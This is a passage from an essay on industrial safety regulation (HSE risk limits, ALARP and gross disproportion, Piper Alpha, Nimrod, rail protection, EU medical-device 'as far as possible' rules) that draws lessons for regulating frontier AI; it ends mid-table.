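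Griesmeyer and Okrent raise a more basic objection to deriving limits from existing risks. They point out that the method assumes people understood and accepted past risks, and they consider neither assumption generally valid. Coalface miners, for example, may have faced a 1 in 1,000 risk because they had no better job available.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

To limit societal risk as well, HSE looked for large accidents whose risk the country had already decided to tolerate. It found two main comparisons, both on the Thames.

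The first was the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. Its specification required the chance of a tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year. The second was the group of oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, which HSE had studied in unusual detail. HSE estimated that, after safety improvements, the chance of an accident there causing more than 1,500 casualties was 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 per year was perhaps the highest risk of a major accident that people would tolerate, and that they might reasonably demand a lower risk where they had a choice, as with nuclear power.

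By 2001 HSE had proposed a more specific criterion, under which the risk from a major industrial site would be intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people were expected more than once in 5,000 years. This limit also came from Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after the improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Its guidance gives even less support for applying the limit to AI.

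A single limit for 50 deaths does not settle what the limit should be for 500. Regulators often extend it with a formula:

F(N) = C / N^a

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula gives a straight line, much like Farmer's.

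If *a* is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The limit then allows accidents killing 10 to 100 people to cause the same average number of deaths per year as accidents killing 100 to 1,000. An exponent above 1 reflects aversion to large accidents, because one accident with 1,000 deaths then counts as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. If *a* is 2, the limit allows each tenfold range of accident sizes to cause, on average, only a tenth as many deaths per year as the range below it.

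A British government committee on dangerous substances used an exponent of 1 in a study of their transport, with no extra allowance for large accidents. The Netherlands chose 2 for hazardous installations in the late 1980s. Dutch policy allowed accidents killing ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, which makes C equal to 0.001. If HSE's 2001 limit is extended with an exponent of 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01. The two lines then give these limits:

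| Number of deaths | British limit per year (*a* = 1) | Dutch limit per year (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter for 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000. The Dutch later treated this limit as a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

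There are reasonable arguments for both exponents. HSE noted that a large accident has consequences beyond the deaths, such as ruined land, political disruption and questions about who was responsible. These might justify a higher exponent, although a regulator could also count them separately. On the other side, a British construction research association argued in 1977 that aversion to large failures had led to disproportionate spending on preventing them. Money spent to prevent one death in a large accident might have prevented several in small ones. The choice matters greatly for AI catastrophes because the gap between the two lines grows with the number of deaths.

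The limit also depends on its starting point. The transport study took the Canvey risk to be 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, whereas HSE's 2001 criterion uses 50 deaths at the same frequency. With an exponent of 1, the 2001 limit is therefore ten times stricter, even though both starting points come from the same group of plants.

These limits apply to one site at a time, so they do not cap the total risk to the country. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 it gave up on a limit for the programme, partly because it did not know how risky future designs would be or how companies would propose to build them. A limit on each AI model would also leave the total risk uncapped. If ten companies each released a model that just met the limit, the total risk could be ten times as high.

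### Why the limits do not replace ALARP

In Britain, an operator that meets the limit still has to satisfy ALARP. HSE described the limit as a basic standard that an operator must meet even if doing so would put it out of business. Just under the limit, HSE expected considerable effort for even a marginal reduction in risk. At the lower end of the tolerable region, it might not be worth spending anything to reduce the risk further.

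In 2001 HSE loosened the limits somewhat. It called its numbers guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and allowed that there might be exceptional reasons to keep an activity whose risk was above the limit. It also extended operators' duty to take reasonably practicable precautions to the broadly acceptable region, where it had said in 1992 that the regulator need not seek further improvements.

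HSE found that its individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, a rate about 20 times lower than the workers' limit. Good practice and ALARP therefore determined most of the precautions that HSE required. HSE could also act on risks below the broadly acceptable level. Gas in the home killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at risk.

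HSE combined the criteria because it saw faults in each. A limit that protects everyone equally can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best available technology everywhere, which resembles AFAP, would make furniture factories adopt the clean-room equipment that medicine manufacturers use.

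HSE can also put an activity in the top region without relying on a number, if it is so hazardous and difficult to control that nobody can be confident any reasonable measure would work. One example is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns into vapour. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967, and HSE kept the ban because controlling the chemical would take a disproportionate effort when alternatives were available. This reasoning is more promising for AI than the numerical limits, because a regulator could judge that a model's safeguards are unreliable without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

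### How the predictions compared with the record

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the best-known early prediction of nuclear accidents, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. By March 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about 0.7 core melts. Cores had melted at least partly in three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 4,700 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate, or seven times if each Fukushima reactor counts separately.

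This comparison is somewhat unfair because the study analysed American designs very different from Chernobyl's. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two would have been up to about 16 per cent even if the prediction had been right. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic, but it can't show by how much. An error of less than a factor of ten is also not bad for a kind of accident that had hardly ever happened when the study was written.

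The record provides much less evidence about the stricter limits. HSE put the chance of a large release from a modern British reactor at significantly less than 1 in 100,000 per year. Britain had about 35 reactors in 1992, and even 30 years without a large release from any of them would rule out only rates above about 1 in 350 per reactor per year.

The accidents are better evidence of what the calculations tended to miss. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, they removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. In both cases, human decisions disabled protections that were supposed to fail independently. HSE judged in 1992 that such human factors would make large releases less than ten times more likely, but admitted that there was too little experience to estimate how often operators would misunderstand the state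 of a plant.

The common cause at Fukushima was a tsunami, which flooded the emergency power supplies of several reactors. In 1992 HSE gave "a massive inrush of seas" as an example of a natural event too unlikely to predict with any confidence. It thought it unreasonable to require plants to show they could survive every such event, and expected very remote natural events to add very little to the calculated risk. HSE was writing about Britain, where large tsunamis are much rarer than in Japan, but its method relied largely on safety margins for the kind of event that caused the disaster.

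Aviation had a similar failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of the system, so it did not class such an activation as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. After the crashes, Congress changed the law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts more emphasis on documenting failures and the time pilots need to respond to them.

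### False precision

Critics had warned about overconfidence before any of these accidents. In 1978 reviewers commissioned by the NRC concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its margins of error, but they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. The study's method was more reliable for finding weak points than for estimating overall risk. It had identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of accidents, and both contributed to Three Mile Island.

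HSE acknowledged that nobody should take a calculated chance of 1 in a million literally. The figure meant roughly that an accident was a hundred times less likely than dying on the roads in a given year. A figure that rough cannot show whether a plant is slightly above or slightly below a limit.

Some rules can make numerical limits less vulnerable to overconfident estimates. A 1978 Canadian proposal, which Griesmeyer and Okrent describe, barred operators from claiming that a special safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 times, whatever their own calculations showed. Operators therefore needed several protections instead of one supposedly near-perfect one.

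J. Bowen, a British writer on risk, had proposed another remedy in 1975. Bowen thought regulators should set a less extreme limit for catastrophes and require very high confidence, perhaps 99 per cent, that the risk was below it, rather than demand ever lower probabilities that operators could hardly demonstrate. Bowen's reason was that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether people had been unlucky or had trusted an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk. This seems a better approach for AI than copying the one-in-a-billion figure, although 99 per cent confidence in even a modest limit would be difficult to justify at present.

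Regulators have also declined to use numbers where they could not calculate them. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because too many factors affect whether and how passengers have to evacuate. HSE limited the reliability that nuclear operators could claim for software. It thought the best anyone could justify was one failure in every 10,000 times the software was needed, since nobody can test all possible inputs and separate teams of programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Operators therefore had to back up computerised protection with a simpler system that did not depend on software.

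Frontier models are software too, and their range of possible inputs is far larger than a reactor computer's. They also face deliberate attacks, which were hard to include in the Canadian proposal's calculations. A safeguard that has blocked 9,999 of 10,000 harmful requests may fail every time once an attacker finds and shares one that works.

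## Safety cases and the gross disproportion test in use, 1988 to 2009

In *Edwards* and *Baker*, employers had to justify their precautions after somebody had been hurt. Since the 1990s, companies that run oil and gas platforms in British waters have had to do so in advance, by convincing a regulator that the risks on each platform are ALARP. The government introduced this duty after a fire that killed 167 people.

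### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The firewalls could not withstand a blast. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst.

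Written permits were supposed to tell each shift about unfinished maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found in 1990 that staff had often not followed the permit system. He also judged that a government inspection a few weeks before the disaster had been superficial. His main remedy was to make the operator, which knew the platform best, show the regulator how it controlled the major hazards. He wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil and gas production.

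The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the central recommendation into law. An operator had to send HSE a safety case for each installation and could not run the installation until HSE accepted the case. The case had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that the operator's measures reduced them to ALARP. HSE could keep a platform shut if its operator had never considered a precaution, as the Coal Board had not in *Edwards*.

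### What inspectors expect

HSE takes much the same approach to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations cover these sites, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains how inspectors should judge an operator's case.

The operator starts with good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, such as official codes, engineering standards and well-established industry methods. HSE prefers standards that remove a hazard or control it with physical engineering over those that rely on procedures and protective equipment. An operator may use a different method if it can show that the risk is no greater.

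The operator then asks, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" HSE expects a systematic list of possible measures and observes that operators can usually find another one short of closing the plant. It commissioned a database of such measures so its assessors could check whether an operator had missed any.

For each measure on the list, the operator considers its cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Professional judgment is often enough, but HSE expects a more thorough analysis as the risk gets closer to the intolerable region. Novel situations usually need quantitative analysis, according to slides from a 2006 meeting of the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA, 2006).

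Finally, the operator must answer a second question about each measure it has rejected: "Why have I not done it?" If the measure looks reasonable on engineering grounds, the operator must adopt it unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE does not let an operator choose a much cheaper but less protective option when a better one is reasonably practicable. The operator must also account for any new risks that a measure creates. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank may protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums.

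### The cost-benefit formula

To compare cost with risk, the operator has to express both in money. It assigns a standard amount, the value of preventing a fatality, to each death that a measure is expected to prevent. This value comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £12.50 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.25 million to prevent one death on average.

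The operator may then refuse a measure only if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

For a measure that makes one kind of accident less likely, the benefit is:

benefit = reduction in yearly frequency × value of the harm per accident × years of operation

Pipeline operators use an equivalent method. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) tells them to divide a measure's yearly cost by the number of deaths it prevents per year, and then by the value of preventing a fatality, now about £2.5 million. Suppose a barrier costs £50,000 a year and reduces expected deaths from 0.010 to 0.006 a year. It costs £50,000 ÷ 0.004 = £12.5 million per death prevented, five times the value of preventing a fatality. If the disproportion factor is 10, the operator must install the barrier, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it.

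The result of the gross disproportion test depends heavily on which costs the operator may include. HSE set out its rules for inspectors in a draft document, *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which the pipeline association UKOPA keeps on its website. The operator can count the costs of installation, maintenance and training, and any production permanently lost during a shutdown. If the shutdown only postpones production, as when oil is extracted later, the operator can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. It can't count costs that fall on other people, such as members of the public.

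If these rules applied to an AI developer, revenue postponed by a delayed release would count for little, and the public's loss from waiting for a useful model would not count at all. But HSE wrote the rules for industrial plants, where a short shutdown usually does the public little harm, so the rules are a weak basis for ignoring a loss such as delayed medical treatment.

According to the draft, a cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a breach of a specific legal duty. It cannot excuse an operator from good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective, and it does not show on its own that a risk is ALARP.

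### HSE's example of a chemical plant

The draft includes a worked example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion could kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

| Harm | Number of people | Value of preventing each case | Benefit over 25 years |
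|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1.25 million | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The first line, for example, is 20 × £1.25 million × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,250. HSE then multiplies the total by a disproportion factor of 10, because an explosion would do so much harm. It concludes that spending up to about £82,000 might be reasonably practicable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

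This sum seems small because the explosion, which could kill 20 people, has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the life of the plant. If 4,000 such plants each spent £82,000, they would spend £328 million to prevent one explosion on average. That is ten times the £32.8 million at which HSE would value the resulting deaths and injuries.

HSE offers the example only as a coarse way to screen measures. It puts a value only on deaths and injuries, although the draft also allows operators to count environmental damage, evacuation and decontamination. It also omits discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits. The draft recommends a rate of at least 3.5 per cent a year for costs and at most 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits, so future safety benefits lose value more slowly than future costs.

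The greatest weakness is the estimated frequency. HSE accepts that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose the company refuses a measure that would eliminate the risk for £200,000, because this is above the £82,000 limit. If the explosion is ten times more likely than the company thinks, the limit should have been £820,000 and the refusal was wrong.

HSE partly anticipates this problem. In the draft, it tells inspectors not to be persuaded by a cost that exceeds the limit by less than three times if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. The company would then need a cost above £246,000 to make a convincing case, unless it had already used the most pessimistic inputs. But this remedy requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be, which we lack for most AI catastrophes.

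### Where the factor of ten came from

The courts have never set a disproportion factor. HSE traces the figures its nuclear inspectors use to its submission to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. There, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its inspectors of other major hazards adopted similar rules of thumb.

HSE has not been consistent about whether 10 is a maximum. The draft checklist describes a factor above 10 as unlikely, and the COMAH guidance mentions 10 as a suggested upper value. But in HSE's general note on major hazards, the factor is at least 10 at the boundary of the intolerable region. Near the bottom of the tolerable region it is at least 1, and possibly at least 2. Between these levels, inspectors use professional judgment. The pipeline association recommends 10 to any member that has not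 set its own figure.

None of these documents derives the factor from evidence about how badly operators underestimate risk, or from what the public would want them to spend. The factor is a convention for giving safety extra weight. It also conflicts with conventional economics, because spending ten times the benefit may use up money that could have prevented more deaths elsewhere. *ALARP*, a journal article on the meaning of the principle, tries to resolve this conflict.

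### Automatic train protection

This objection was central to a long dispute about British railways. Automatic train protection monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash, which killed 35 people, recommended it for the national network. British Rail tried it on two routes, but estimated that fitting it across the whole network would cost more than £10 million for each death prevented. In 1995 the government accepted that this was too expensive.

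Two years later, an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a goods train, killing seven people. The express had automatic train protection on board from the trial, but it was switched off. In October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles away, and collided with another express, killing 31 people. The commuter train's operator, Thames Trains, had decided against fitting automatic train protection after a cost-benefit analysis. Another analysis after the crash supported the same conclusion.

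HSE valued a prevented death at about £1 million in 2001, so British Rail's estimate implied that the system's costs were roughly ten or more times its benefits. That ratio was around the top of HSE's range, and the gross disproportion test did not clearly require the system. The calculation had already allowed for occasional fatal collisions, so the crashes did not prove it wrong.

Shortly before Ladbroke Grove, the government had nevertheless required by regulation a cheaper warning and braking system, which stops most trains that pass a red signal but works less well at high speed. Even this system cost several times the standard value for each death it was expected to prevent. In 2001 a joint inquiry by Lord Cullen and John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, recommended a more advanced system for fast lines as well. They recognised that its cost per life saved was far above the usual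 level, but also gave weight to public concern about train crashes.

Researchers later tested whether the public places a much higher value on preventing deaths in train crashes. In a study reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), 78 people in focus groups chose between small increases in their risk of dying in different ways. They dreaded train accidents more than many other causes of death, but they also cared about how large each risk already was, and the risk of dying in a train accident was very low. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the team recommended the same value for preventing a rail death as for a road death, which was then £1.38 million.

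A second team asked people to set priorities as citizens. Respondents clearly preferred preventing rail deaths to preventing the deaths of car drivers, but largely because the questions described the drivers as responsible for their own accidents. When the team adjusted for blame, a prevented rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as a prevented death in a car. That ratio would raise a £1.38 million value to about £1.6 million, far below £10 million.

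These results are fairly strong evidence that the spending did not reflect what people would pay for their own safety, but weaker evidence that it was a mistake. The economist Michael Spackman, who reviewed the research on public concern for Chilton and colleagues, concluded that a cost-benefit analysis can never include everything that matters. People may also want the government to act after a disaster because they no longer trust the companies' assurances, and a survey about small personal risks does not measure that.

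HSE kept most of this concern out of individual ALARP decisions. Its older note for inspectors, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, uses Ladbroke Grove as an example of an accident with political consequences. The note tells inspectors to consider the number of possible deaths in a particular ALARP decision and to leave wider public concern to those who write the regulations. The government took a similar approach with trains, requiring the cheaper system by law instead of waiting for each company to decide that it was reasonably practicable.

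But the separation is not complete. In the same note, HSE warns that measures it once considered grossly disproportionate may stop being so after an accident or a public inquiry. One possible example is giving each offshore platform its own standby vessel, when several installations had previously shared one. An accident may show that a risk was larger than people thought, which is a good reason to reconsider. But if only the level of concern has changed, either the old decision was too lax or the new one is too strict. A standard that becomes adequate only after the first accident is of little use against a catastrophe that could kill millions.

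### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail before anyone compares costs and benefits. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked and reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had carried this hazard for decades, and the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case in which they should have found it.

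The Nimrod Review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly. Many of those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document that it was safe.

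Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how this one was prepared. Haddon-Cave largely agreed and did not recommend abandoning the method. He wanted shorter documents, written mainly by people who knew the aircraft and focused on its most important risks. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe.

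Poor practice is a convincing explanation for the Nimrod accident, since a careful inspection could have found fuel pipes close to a source of heat. It is a weaker defence of safety cases in general, because people can blame poor practice after any accident. A regulator needs to be able to recognise a bad safety case before an accident happens. The offshore regulations gave this job to HSE, which was independent of the oil companies and could refuse permission to operate. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, was largely responsible for approving its own aircraft.

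### Accidents that could kill many people

HSE is now rewriting its instructions to inspectors. HSE (2025) describes its 2001 ALARP guidelines as historical and under review, and it has marked its COMAH guidance and its general note on major hazards as withdrawn. HSE still relies on the three regions of risk, whose principles have not changed. The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people therefore remains part of its framework, but inspectors have less settled guidance on how much more an operator should spend once it meets the limit.

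The older documents gave possible mass deaths extra weight in several ways. Inspectors could require a higher disproportion factor for a site near a hospital or many children, because evacuation would be harder. If an accident could have very severe consequences, HSE gave more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure was improbable. Where the evidence was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure, HSE took a precautionary approach. It expected the operator to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight, even if the chance of serious harm was remote, provided there was a plausible explanation of how it could happen.

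This precautionary rule, like the reasoning behind the ban on 2-naphthylamine, does not require an agreed probability, so it suits frontier AI better than the chemical plant formula does. But it leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment, because it sets no limit on how much a reasonable measure can cost.

Other parts of the guidance gave large accidents less weight. HSE had tried a measure of societal risk that gave extra weight to large accidents, but in the COMAH guidance it preferred the average number of deaths per year because researchers had recently questioned the extra weighting. When that average is used, any extra weight for large accidents has to come from the disproportion factor.

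HSE also did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, under the policy described in the COMAH guidance, and operators were to take the cheaper measures voluntarily. Yet HSE told inspectors in its general note on major hazards that an operator must adopt a measure if either individual or societal risk made it reasonably practicable. An AI developer could avoid enforcement under such a policy if its model gave each person only a tiny chance of dying, but in a catastrophe that would kill millions at once.

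## The dispute over "as far as possible" in medical devices, 1993 to 2026

Manufacturers of medical devices in the European Union had to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP), whereas British operators could refuse a precaution if its cost was grossly disproportionate. EU law did not define the phrase until 2017, and regulators and companies disagreed about whether it allowed manufacturers to consider cost at all. Their dispute is probably the best evidence of how AFAP works in practice, because so many companies had to apply it and each had to decide when to stop reducing risk.

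### An undefined phrase

*Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (Council of the European Communities, 1993) contained the main rules and covered most devices, from surgical sutures to X-ray machines. A manufacturer first had to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" through safe design and construction. It then had to protect people from the risks it could not eliminate, for example with alarms, and tell users about any that remained. The benefits to the patient had to justify the remaining risks.

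For radiation, the directive required manufacturers to reduce exposure only as far as was compatible with the device's purpose, since an X-ray machine has to emit X-rays to work. The general requirement had no such limit.

The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, mention cost twice. One requires anyone interpreting the duty to reduce risk to take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The other calls for discretion on similar grounds. Recitals can help a court interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. Because the directive left "as far as possible" undefined, the recitals are fairly strong evidence that legislators expected manufacturers to consider cost, though not of how much weight it should carry.

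In practice, manufacturers relied more on technical standards than on the directive itself. If a company followed a harmonised standard (a European standard that the authorities had listed for this purpose), regulators had to presume that its device met the corresponding legal requirements. For riskier devices, a notified body (an independent organisation that a government authorises to certify products) also had to check the company's design or quality system. The European Commission or a member state could object if it thought a standard fell short of the law.

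### A standard that let manufacturers set the limit

ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), was the widely accepted standard for managing device risks. The Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces the standard's 2007 edition in full. ISO left it to the manufacturer to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

An annex suggested that manufacturers might find it convenient to use ALARP and sort risks into three regions, much as HSE does. They could ignore negligible risks, which ISO compared to the everyday risks that everyone tolerates. Risks above the manufacturer's own limit were unacceptable unless the medical benefits outweighed them. The manufacturer had to reduce risks in between to the lowest practicable level, taking account of the device's benefits and the cost of further reductions.

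ISO divided practicability into two parts. Technical practicability was the ability to reduce a risk regardless of cost. This ability was in doubt if, for example, the device would have so many alarms that they confused the user. Economic practicability was the ability to reduce a risk without making the device "an unsound economic proposition". ISO gave the example of duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator, which might fail this test.

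This was a looser test than gross disproportion, because it depended on whether the product would still be viable, not on how much harm the precaution would prevent. A company might therefore reject a cheap and effective precaution if its device was barely profitable, or have to pay for a wasteful one if the device was very profitable. ISO warned manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify "unnecessary risk", but did not define that term.

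Before 2010, many medical device companies gave each risk a score for probability and severity and took no further action on risks with low scores. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) describe this as the norm in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, a study of how the Commission borrowed the "as far as possible" wording for AI.

### The Commission's objection

ISO's regular review of the 2007 edition ended in October 2010 with a broad majority in favour of keeping it. The Commission formally objected a month later. A little over three years earlier, the European Court had dismissed the Commission's case against "reasonably practicable" in British workplace law. In *14971 and AFAP*, the quality engineer Dan O'Leary (2023) traces the objection to a complaint from Sweden.

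The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) responded with a new European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012). It kept ISO's requirements unchanged but added annexes on how they differed from European law. The annex on the 1993 directive lists seven "content deviations". The first five concern when a manufacturer may stop reducing risk:

| Deviation | What ISO allowed | What the directive required, according to CEN |
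|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible risks | The manufacturer could ignore them | It had to reduce every risk, however small, and weigh it against the benefits |
| 2. Acceptable risks | The manufacturer could set its own threshold | It could not apply any threshold until it had reduced all risks and weighed them against the benefits |
| 3. Cost | The manufacturer could use ALARP, including its economic part | It could not use economic considerations to limit risk reduction |
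| 4. Weighing risks and benefits | The manufacturer could skip this if the risk was below its threshold | It had to do this for each risk and for all of them together |
| 5. Types of precaution | The manufacturer could stop once one type had made the risk acceptable | It had to use safe design, protective measures and information together, unless the extra measures would not improve safety |

The other two deviations concern what safe design means and whether warning users reduces a risk. CEN held that manufacturers could not count the information they gave users as a further risk reduction.

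The third deviation caused the most argument. According to CEN, the directive required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers and notified bodies therefore could not use the economic part of ALARP.

Together, the first three deviations meant that a manufacturer could not stop reducing a risk on the grounds allowed by the two rival criteria: that the risk was below a fixed level, as under a numerical limit, or that the next precaution cost too much, as under ALARP. The clearest remaining ground for stopping was in the fifth deviation, under which manufacturers could omit measures that would not improve safety.

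CEN's legal case for the third deviation was weak. The annex's words about economic considerations are not in the directive, and the annex does not mention the directive's recitals, which support the opposite reading. CEN also labelled the annexes "informative", and only the European Court could have given a binding interpretation. But a manufacturer that disagreed with CEN could no longer rely on the standard alone to show that it had complied with the law.

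### Whether cost should count

The Commission apparently feared that manufacturers would put business interests ahead of safety. This concern was reasonable because, under the 2007 standard, the same company estimated the risk, chose the acceptable level and judged whether a precaution would make its product uneconomic, and it profited if it decided to do less. Patients bore the risk but usually couldn't check any of this. British regulators had responded to a similar conflict of interest by weighting the comparison of cost and risk towards safety, whereas the Commission excluded cost completely.

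The main opposing argument is that an expensive precaution can also harm patients. Suppose a town has £100,000 to spend on public defibrillators (all figures here are invented). It can buy 100 ordinary ones at £1,000 each, or 50 at £2,000 each with every critical component duplicated. A defibrillator that always worked would save one life every 50 years on average. The ordinary model fails one time in 100, and the duplicated model never fails.

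- 100 ordinary defibrillators save 100 × 1/50 × 0.99 = 1.98 lives a year.
- 50 duplicated defibrillators save 50 × 1/50 = 1 life a year.

The safer device would save only about half as many people. If a manufacturer duplicated the components because it was possible, each device would carry less risk, but more people would die without one.

This argument is convincing where buyers pay for the precaution and some patients go without the device as a result. It does not apply where a company could pay for the precaution out of its profits and keep the device's price the same. A rule could therefore let manufacturers consider patients' access to treatment but not their own profits. Neither the 2007 standard nor the 2012 annexes drew that distinction clearly.

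### The notified bodies' answer

The notified bodies, which had to enforce the new interpretation, found it difficult to apply. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (October 2014) complained that a strict reading of "as far as possible" created practical problems, such as "where to stop in reducing risk" before selling a product, and warned that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices.

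The group proposed four end-points for risk reduction. A manufacturer could stop when:

1. it had met a harmonised standard that specified state-of-the-art precautions for that kind of device;
2. it had met another recognised national or international standard or publication, if no harmonised standard was available;
3. it had assessed the best means of reducing the risk for itself, if there was no suitable publication, and had set criteria using historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art;
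4. further precautions would not improve safety.

Only the last of these is close to the literal meaning of "as far as possible". The others let a manufacturer stop when it has done what experts in the field currently expect, even if it could do more.

The group accepted that manufacturers must not trade safety for business advantage. Without openly defending ALARP, it added that economic considerations "will always be relevant in decision-making processes". Its solution was to make each manufacturer document its end-points so that a notified body could inspect them. The body could then see where a company had stopped reducing risk, but not necessarily whether cost was the real reason.

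The paper also weakened the duty less obviously, by assuming that "risk" in the directives meant what ISO called "unacceptable risk". The group's reason was that the directives, written some 20 years earlier, had used the word loosely. On that assumption, a manufacturer has to reduce only the risks that are already unacceptable, and most of the first two deviations disappear. The group then recommended treating a risk as acceptable if death or serious deterioration of health was unlikely. This is a poor rule for severe hazards because it doesn't distinguish an unlikely event that kills one person from one that kills thousands, and an AI developer could use it to dismiss almost any catastrophe.

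The group had reason to prefer a lenient interpretation, since 12 of its 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations and only six worked for notified bodies. The Commission did not accept the paper, and the group said so on the cover. Manufacturers therefore had practical guidance that assessors from several notified bodies had helped write, but no assurance that it was legally correct.

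### The 2017 definition

The EU replaced the directive with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which took full effect in May 2021. It defines the disputed duty as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The 1993 directive had applied roughly this limit to radiation, and the regulation extends it to every kind of risk.

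The standard example of this limit is an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue and seals blood vessels with a high-frequency current. The current enters the patient through a small tip, where it produces intense heat, and leaves through a large pad on the skin. If the pad is not attached properly, the current can concentrate in a small area and burn the patient.

The manufacturer can reduce the risk of burns by lowering the power, but below a certain level the unit no longer works. The following invented figures compare four power settings across 10,000 operations. The benefit is the number of bleeding complications that surgeons avoid by using the unit instead of a scalpel. For simplicity, a complication and a burn count as equally serious.

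| Power | Complications avoided | Burns caused | Benefit-risk ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | 10 | 20 | 190 |
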